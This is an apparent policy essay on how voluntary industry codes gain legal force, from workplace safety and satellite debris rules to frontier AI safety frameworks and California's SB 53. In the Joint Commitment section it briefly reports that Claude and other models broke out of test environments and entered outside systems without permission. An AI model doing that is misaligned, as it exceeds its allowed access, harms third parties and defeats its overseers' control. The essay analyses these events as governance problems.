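A statute that refers to a code can make it binding on a whole industry at once, including companies that had no part in writing it. In 1970 Congress gave the new federal workplace safety agency two years to adopt existing industry standards as law without the usual public procedure. The agency adopted hundreds, including one on the shape of toilet seats. Many of them had been written as advice. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one because the agency had changed the industry's "should" to "shall". The following year the agency withdrew about 900 of its rules as pointless. If lawmakers name a fixed edition of a code, it can go out of date, as happened with the California bill on DNA screening. If they adopt whichever edition is current, they let the people who write the code change the law.

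The European Union uses codes and standards as proof of compliance for many products. EU law requires toys to be safe, for example, and if a manufacturer follows the official European technical standard, its toys are presumed to comply. It may use another design, but then it has to demonstrate safety itself. The standard is voluntary, but most companies follow it because that is cheaper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models works in a similar way.

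Courts can give a code some force even if no legislator or regulator has mentioned it. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug companies did not supply radios, and the owners argued that they had done what everyone else did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against them because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Following an industry code is therefore useful evidence of care but not a complete defence. Unlike most of these techniques, negligence law also lets an injured person cite the code against a company that never signed it. However, it works only after someone has been hurt and can prove that the carelessness caused the injury.

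In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken promise as a deceptive business practice, even if the promise was voluntary. In 2011 Google settled an FTC case over the privacy of its Buzz social network and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A year later the FTC alleged that Google had placed tracking cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser after telling them it wouldn't, and that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. Google paid $22.5 million, but only because it had allegedly broken the earlier order. A first offence usually costs much less. A company can also protect itself by promising less, or by promising only to "aim" for something.

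### Debris rules enter the licences

In low orbits the thin upper atmosphere slows dead satellites and rocket stages until they fall and mostly burn up. This usually takes a few years from 550 km but can take centuries from 800 km, so operators at the higher altitude have to use fuel to bring their satellites down.

In 2002 a committee of the world's main space agencies published guidelines that treated 25 years as a reasonable limit on how long an object should stay in low orbit (below 2,000 km) after its mission. The UN guidelines of 2007 advised operators to avoid a long-term presence in low orbit but gave no number of years. The agencies' guidelines had more influence on later law. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's yearly report on debris, describes them as a baseline for non-binding policies, national legislation and technical standards. France, for instance, passed a space law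 in 2008 that required operators to get authorisation, and wrote a 25-year limit into the technical rules that followed.

In 2000 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began requiring applicants for one new type of satellite service to disclose how they would limit debris, and by 2004 it had extended the requirement to satellites generally. Operators normally used the 25-year limit in their plans, and the FCC could hold them to those plans.

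In September 2022 the FCC replaced the 25-year benchmark with a binding five-year limit because it thought leaving satellites to come down over decades was no longer sustainable. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks said most new systems in low orbit did not need 25 years, SpaceNews reported. Like the pesticide exporters, many satellite operators faced a rule that would cost them little. The rule also covers foreign satellites whose owners want to serve American customers.

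The main objection was about legal authority. Leaders of the House science committee doubted that Congress had given a radio regulator power over debris, and they asked the FCC to delay the vote. Any regulator can face this challenge if it puts a code into its licences that covers more than its own subject. The FCC adopted the five-year rule anyway, with a two-year transition. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the rule into effect that August, and it applies to satellites launched after late September 2024.

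### The five-year rule in 2026

The FCC kept the five-year de-orbit limit when it rewrote its satellite rules in July 2026, but loosened it in two places. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) requires applicants to certify that their satellites "will be designed and operated to de-orbit" within five years. The draft had said that they would de-orbit. Amazon and Telesat objected that nobody can guarantee events outside their control, and the commission agreed. The rule on operating satellites also now has an exception for "catastrophic failure of satellite components".

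The exception is reasonable because a satellite that has lost power can't respond to a command to deorbit. But it reduces the pressure to build reliable satellites, and its effect will depend largely on how strictly the commission defines a catastrophic failure.

The change in how the FCC checks debris plans may matter more than the change in wording. Operators still have to file a plan and follow it, but the FCC no longer has to review or approve the plan before granting a licence. If an application meets the rules, the FCC presumes that granting it is in the public interest. Verizon warned that relying on certifications could let errors through. The FCC answered that applicants sign under penalty of perjury, that competitors and the public can read the filings, and that a false statement could put the licence at risk.

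The same order made other duties stricter. Applicants used to certify that they would respond to collision warnings, but the rules now directly require every operator that receives a warning to take all possible steps to reduce the risk. Operators must share data on their satellites' locations, and those outside geostationary orbit must report twice a year on close approaches, failed satellites and re-entries. The regime therefore regulates conduct in orbit more strictly than before, with less checking before launch.

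NASA had suggested going further by having satellites in large constellations, meaning fleets of many satellites working together, steer themselves down and stay able to dodge other objects until they reach an altitude of about 250 km. The FCC declined for now because neither agency had defined "large constellation".

The order also describes a voluntary scheme that could become part of a licence. The Commerce Department has proposed a certificate that companies could seek for new kinds of space mission. The FCC said it would write these certificates into its own licences as far as it could, and might excuse holders from submitting the same information twice.

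A separate American agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, is responsible for rockets. *Space Debris Regulations*, a blog post by the company SpaceNexus, reports that in early 2026 the agency withdrew its proposed 25-year rule for upper stages and spacecraft. If so, American satellites have a five-year limit, but the rocket stages that put them in orbit may have no equivalent.

### What the compliance figures can show

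Compliance with the debris regime appears high for lighter satellites but much lower for heavier ones. ESA estimates that between 86 and 99 per cent (depending on size) of satellites under 1,000 kg that reached the end of their missions since 2020 were in orbits that meet the 25-year limit. For heavier satellites the figure is 57 per cent.

Most of the lighter satellites comply without any action by their operators, because their orbits are low enough for the atmosphere to bring them down in time. ESA reports that constellations dominate the result for satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg, and that almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites meet the limit naturally. The growth of constellations can therefore raise the average compliance rate even if no operator changes its practices.

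Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 satellites retire in one year from very low orbits, where all of them fall by the deadline, and another 100 retire from higher orbits, where operators bring down 40. The compliance rate is 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. A few years later, 900 retire from the low orbits and 100 from the higher ones, where operators still bring down 40. The compliance rate is now 94 per cent, but operators still leave 60 satellites a year in orbits that are too high.

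Companies have commercial reasons to fly satellites low. Signals take less time to reach the ground, and when a company has thousands of satellites at one altitude, its dead satellites are most likely to hit its own working ones. In 2018 SpaceX asked the FCC to let it move its first Starlink satellites from about 1,150 km down to 550 km, partly because failed ones would fall sooner. The FCC's rules may have contributed to that choice, since SpaceX had to explain its debris plans to get a licence. But SpaceX made the request four years before the five-year rule, and most of the satellites that have retired since 2020 were launched before the rule applied to anyone.

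In the terms Shaffer and Pollack borrow from Raustiala, the high figures show compliance but are weak evidence of effectiveness. Satellites in higher orbits are a better test, because their operators have to spend fuel to comply. Over the last decade, the share of these satellites that cleared low orbit rose overall, but varied between 5 and 85 per cent from year to year. The share that met a five-year limit varied between 5 and 65 per cent. The improvement is encouraging, although constellations account for part of it too, and ESA warns that all its compliance figures are estimates that can change between reports.

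The share of rocket stages that operators deliberately steer back into the atmosphere also rose, from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade. ESA links some of this increase to constellation launches.

ESA judges present compliance too low to keep low orbit usable in the long run. It says the usual target of 90 per cent successful disposal won't reduce debris and the rate needs to approach 100 per cent. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023. It also requires that a retired satellite have less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre before it re-enters. These rules bind nobody else, but ESA hopes other operators will copy them.

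### The EU Space Act

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act, which would go further than a licence rule by putting debris limits in a statute. The Act is partly meant to replace the separate space laws of about a dozen member states, and it would also apply to foreign operators that serve European customers.

The European Parliament's industry committee backed the proposed EU Space Act on 19 November 2026. The rules would cover collision risk, satellite security against threats such as hacking, and the environmental effects of space activity, including debris, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). *EPP boosts competitiveness in space*, a statement from the centre-right European People's Party Group, presents the vote mainly as help for European companies.

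*US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (Faleti, 2026) reports that American officials challenged both the Act's rules for operators outside Europe and proposed reciprocity requirements for foreign companies. The objection to the Act's reach outside Europe is hard to reconcile with American practice, since the FCC also sets conditions for foreign satellite operators that want American customers. In March 2026 the FCC asked for comments on making access to the American market depend on how other countries treat American operators.

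The Act is also disputed within Europe. SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reported the latest setback on 8 December. The Act can't become law until the governments and the Parliament approve the same text, so for now European operators remain under their own country's space law, if it has one.

### The EU's disinformation code

Debris limits suit a licence because an outsider can measure an orbit. Online disinformation is much harder to define, and a government that wrote detailed rules about it could end up deciding what people may say. The EU therefore began with self-regulation. According to the European Commission, companies agreed on a Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022 so that it could be recognised under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

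The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a binding EU law on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The law does not specify exactly which measures are enough, and the code helps to clarify this.

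In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July. The Commission called the code a benchmark for compliance and said that full adherence "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigation measure". This is weaker than the presumption a toy maker gets, because "may" leaves the Commission free to decide that a company that followed the code still did too little.

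Outside auditors must now check every year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments under the code. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) counts 43 commitments, including stopping disinformation from earning advertising money, labelling political advertising and supporting researchers and fact-checkers. If auditors find that a platform has broken a commitment, for example by still paying advertising money to channels that spread disinformation, the platform has a month to report how it will fix the problem or explain why it won't. If the Commission thinks the platform is failing in its general duty to reduce risks, it can use the audit as evidence and eventually impose a fine.

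Breaking the code does not itself infringe the DSA, as LexBlog explains. Companies don't have to join, and they can leave. However, the DSA's preamble says regulators may take into account a company's unexplained refusal to take part. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, describes such codes as formally voluntary but capable of having legal consequences in practice, and says the boundary is still unclear.

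Companies reduced their commitments shortly before the code gained this legal weight. Signatories choose which of the code's 128 measures to accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that in early 2025 platforms cut the number they had accepted by 31 per cent. Microsoft and Google withdrew from the fact-checking measures entirely, and platforms also cut commitments on political advertising and access for researchers. Microsoft argued that the fact-checking measures were disproportionate, but Democracy Reporting International found the companies' explanations mostly vague or insufficient.

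The timing suggests that the prospect of audits made companies more careful about what they signed, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Platforms were turning against professional fact-checking at the time for political and commercial reasons, and Meta had just announced that it would end its programme in the United States. Agence Europe also points out that the platforms had sought DSA recognition for a separate code on online hate speech, so legal weight did not deter them in that case.

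The code the Commission endorsed was therefore easier to enforce than the 2022 version, but the companies had promised less. The platforms' first reports since the code gained its new status cover July to December 2025, according to the European Commission. The companies write these reports themselves, so the audits will be a better guide to whether the remaining commitments are working.

### What happened when X left

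X, formerly Twitter, left the code in May 2023. At the time the code was voluntary and leaving carried no penalty. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began to apply to X that August, whether or not it belonged to the code.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023, partly to determine whether its measures against manipulated information were effective. These measures included Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. By leaving the EU's voluntary disinformation code, X had given up a recognised way to show that it was reducing risks, so it had to defend its own methods.

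In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to data. The DSA has specific rules on all three, so the Commission did not need the code to prove its case. When it announced the fine, the Commission was still investigating X's handling of illegal content and manipulated information. That part of the case depends on the general duty to reduce risks, where the code could matter, and has taken longer to settle.

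## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what happened to the promises

X could leave the EU's disinformation code, but it still had to obey the law behind the code. Until 2025, almost no such law backed frontier AI companies' safety promises. The table lists the main promises and who, if anyone, checks them.

| Date | Instrument | Companies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7, later 16 | Nobody |
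| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16, later 20 | Nobody, but companies must publish a safety framework |
| August 2024 | Federal testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | A government institute tests models |
| June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary review | Any developer of a covered model that volunteers | Federal agencies test models |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Joint Commitment | 6 | Auditors the companies hire |
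| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 9 or 10 | Nobody yet |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Nobody |

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Analysts at the think tank CNAS (2023) thought the first group of signatories was meaningful because it included most of the companies able to build frontier models. But one of the analysts, Michael Depp, added that going further would take an act of Congress.

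The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the firm attack them to find dangerous abilities. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. All eight commitments were to last until regulations covered the same subjects.

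Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the announcement was aimed explicitly at frontier models. The original wording covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4, the leading model at the time. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

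Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the commitments. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

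The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

These scores could be too low, because a company that published nothing got a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company might, for example, guard its model weights well and prefer not to explain how. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting weights as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be the right one, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average can't be higher than 21 per cent.

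The scores could also be too high. Eight of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images even though they made no models that produce either, which added four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points, to their scores. Every company also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

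The more basic limit is that the study measures whether companies kept their commitments, not whether the commitments changed what they did. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but a company selling a model would do that without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

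### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. They promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

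Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a safety policy by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). Elon Musk's xAI published a draft by the deadline and said it would finish the policy within three months, but took about six.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the other twelve in December 2025 for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best passage on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent.

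The test is severe, and SaferAI's staff helped to write the standard it uses. It also covers only what the documents promise, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The pattern of the scores is more informative than their level. Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for setting out how they decide whether a model goes ahead, but none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider can therefore find out who will make the decision at most companies, but has little basis for judging whether it was right. Most of the frameworks also qualify their most demanding promises, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate".

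All twelve scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### Revisions to the frameworks

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding rules, accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety commitments, or finding ways around them, within about two years.

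Anthropic made the strongest commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first such framework, sorted models by how dangerous they were and committed the company to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level, whatever its competitors did. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. Shortly before the release, though, Anthropic had amended the policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

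In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second category. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its reasons were that governments had not acted, that tests of dangerous abilities had produced less clear-cut results than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

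OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that its product usage rules were a better way to deal with it.

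In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. In the February 2025 version, it promised regular testing but no longer specified those intervals. It also warned that whether Google adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society much less good if only one company uses them.

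This reasoning is partly right, because if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the dangerous model still gets built. But the promise to stop was valuable because it would hold under competitive pressure, and all three companies have now added competitors' behaviour to its conditions. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies which measure risk relative to one another could lower their standards together. The changes are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold, which had no exception for what competitors do.

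Some promises became more specific over the same period. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of its safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. OpenAI's 2025 revision requires staff to give an internal advisory group separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards before a high-risk release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

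The promises mostly became more specific about documentation and less specific about when the companies would pause. A report takes some staff time, but a company that pauses could lose its place in the market.

### Testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These agreements are also voluntary, but unlike the 2023 commitments they let somebody outside the company examine the models.

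*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that President Trump issued a broader order on 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) sets out the order's main terms. Developers of certain frontier models may give the government brief, limited access to them before release, so that officials can test for threats to national security and cybersecurity. The order also creates a clearinghouse for information on AI and cyberattacks. Companies that take part get no legal protection in return.

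Under the scheme, a developer can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and trusted partners also get early access. The scheme covers only models above a certain level of hacking ability, which is set through a classified process, so the public can't tell which models should have been reviewed.

On 12 June, eleven days after the order, the government used a binding power instead, taking export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. ARI reports that this effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and that officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Press reports within days suggested that the government might ease the action against Anthropic. Still, any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that officials may act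 if they are unhappy, which makes the review less voluntary than its terms suggest. The rules are also less predictable than they would be under a licence, which has written conditions.

### The Joint Commitment

That summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into computer systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents.

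On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a short accord at the White House. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. News reports use two names for the document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four parts:

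1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
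4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of them and make sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories left room for a law, however. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) quotes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

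Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing parts of this. Nine months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had scored the frameworks on three closely related criteria, and those scores give a rough idea of how much was new. The table leaves out Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

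| Closest criterion, December 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

So the accord goes well beyond what Google, Meta and xAI had already put in their own frameworks, but adds less to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic scored high for external audit, but its reviewers were to check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

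The accord could easily end up with the same limitation. Auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Responsible Care's independent certifiers had a similar task, and their visits had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions. The auditors' reports also go to the board, and none of the four parts requires a company to publish them.

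The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after its AI task force met the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Jerusalem Post) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

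LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, more accurately describes the pledges as still voluntary, and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even so, outsiders will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, whereas few of the 2023 commitments could be checked so easily.

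Hiring an independent checker may be difficult. ARI argues that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, and that the government will have to do the work itself at first.

### Paris and Dumfries House

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but the published versions list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the text is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch version dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Unlike the Canadian version, it also includes "verification" among the matters needing urgent results.

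Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both the Paris list and the Joint Commitment. Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere signed in Paris but not in Washington, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did the reverse. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call.

Parts of it are more concrete than the earlier pledges. Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which matters after a summer in which models escaped from test environments. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so outsiders can compare them. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about severe risks.

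Other parts are weaker, and the text sets no deadlines. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reports the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A company would have to obey many such standards anyway, and where a country has no such standards, the promise requires nothing.

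The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to LaCasse, the ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping them under human control, as well as prudence, fairness and human dignity. He thinks it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Under the usual legal test, which is whether the signatories intended to be bound, they almost certainly aren't. They are also the least precise of all these instruments, and a company could probably defend almost any conduct under them.

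### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Supporters' first argument for voluntary measures is that they are fast and flexible. Wang and colleagues, though not enthusiastic about such measures, accept that they let companies try different methods and use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. After the September accord, Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step but listed questions it leaves open. Zuckerberg defended it more modestly, telling reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

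BBB National Programs, which has a stake in the question because it runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, argues more convincingly that courts and regulators often judge reasonable conduct by voluntary standards long before anyone writes them into law. The AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is already a common reference point of this kind. But BBB National Programs doesn't think the June order on testing qualifies, because accountability needs published standards and independent evaluation, and a private exchange between a company and officials provides neither.

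Critics of the accord reply that the incentives are wrong. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing just after the hacking incidents. ARI wants government to set and enforce the standards, with advice from the companies. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can give the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest the same risk, since modest company programmes made people less supportive of strict rules.

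The record so far supports each side on different promises. Companies have largely kept the promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell, such as describing their models' abilities and joining forums, and the leading developers have let outsiders test some models before release. These are gains over 2022, when outsiders had no right to expect them. The promise to stop, which critics care about most, has fared much worse. Two of the three leading developers qualified it in 2025, before any government had tried to hold them to it, and the third did so in 2026.

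## Which AI promises have become law

The promise to publish a safety framework has gone further into law than any other promise by frontier AI companies. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and in September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish them.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

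According to the California Legislature's official digest, the main extra duty is to write, implement and publish a framework. The framework must explain how the company decides which abilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also regularly tell the state's emergency services office about risks from models it uses internally.

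Only catastrophic risks count under the law, which defines them as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

California's SB 53 gave legal force to the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Before the law, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations.

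On Abbott and colleagues' scales, SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a strong obligation but leaves its precision to the company. Suppose one company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that exceeds a stated threshold. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law. A second company that promises to test "as appropriate" can skip the test at much less legal risk. No official has to approve either framework in advance, and the law doesn't set the threshold.

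The fine is also small. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so the law has little means of enforcing its duties on smaller ones, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model.

Other parts of SB 53 give companies less discretion. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They also can't stop certain employees from disclosing dangers to public safety.

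Supporters see the freedom SB 53 gives companies as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to fix good rules now, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies therefore design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, which the state collects for later laws. This is close to the "learning by doing" that Victor credited to the voluntary pesticide scheme, except that the reporting is compulsory. It is too early to tell how well it works, because the emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027.

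### The provisions that dropped out

An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry.

In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed the requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The final law requires companies only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Anthropic supported the bill while it was in the Assembly, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

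CSIS concludes from several states' bills that the most demanding versions have failed and that modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, have passed. California fits this pattern well. Most of the companies its law covers had already published a framework, which limits how much credit the law deserves. Its biggest effects were probably to stop companies from withdrawing or quietly rewriting their frameworks and to require them to report incidents to the state.

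### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, and said the policy would describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

Companies have a legal reason to keep two documents. If a company files its most ambitious policy as its official framework, any ambitious commitment in it can lead to a penalty. With two documents, it can limit the legal one to what it is sure of doing and put its less certain aims in the other. The platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code did something similar when they cut their commitments just before auditors began checking them.

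The drawback is that readers may credit a company for the ambitious document when only the cautious one is enforceable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise was in its voluntary policy, so the law's rules on changing a framework probably didn't apply. Those rules would have made little difference anyway, since they only require a company to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did.

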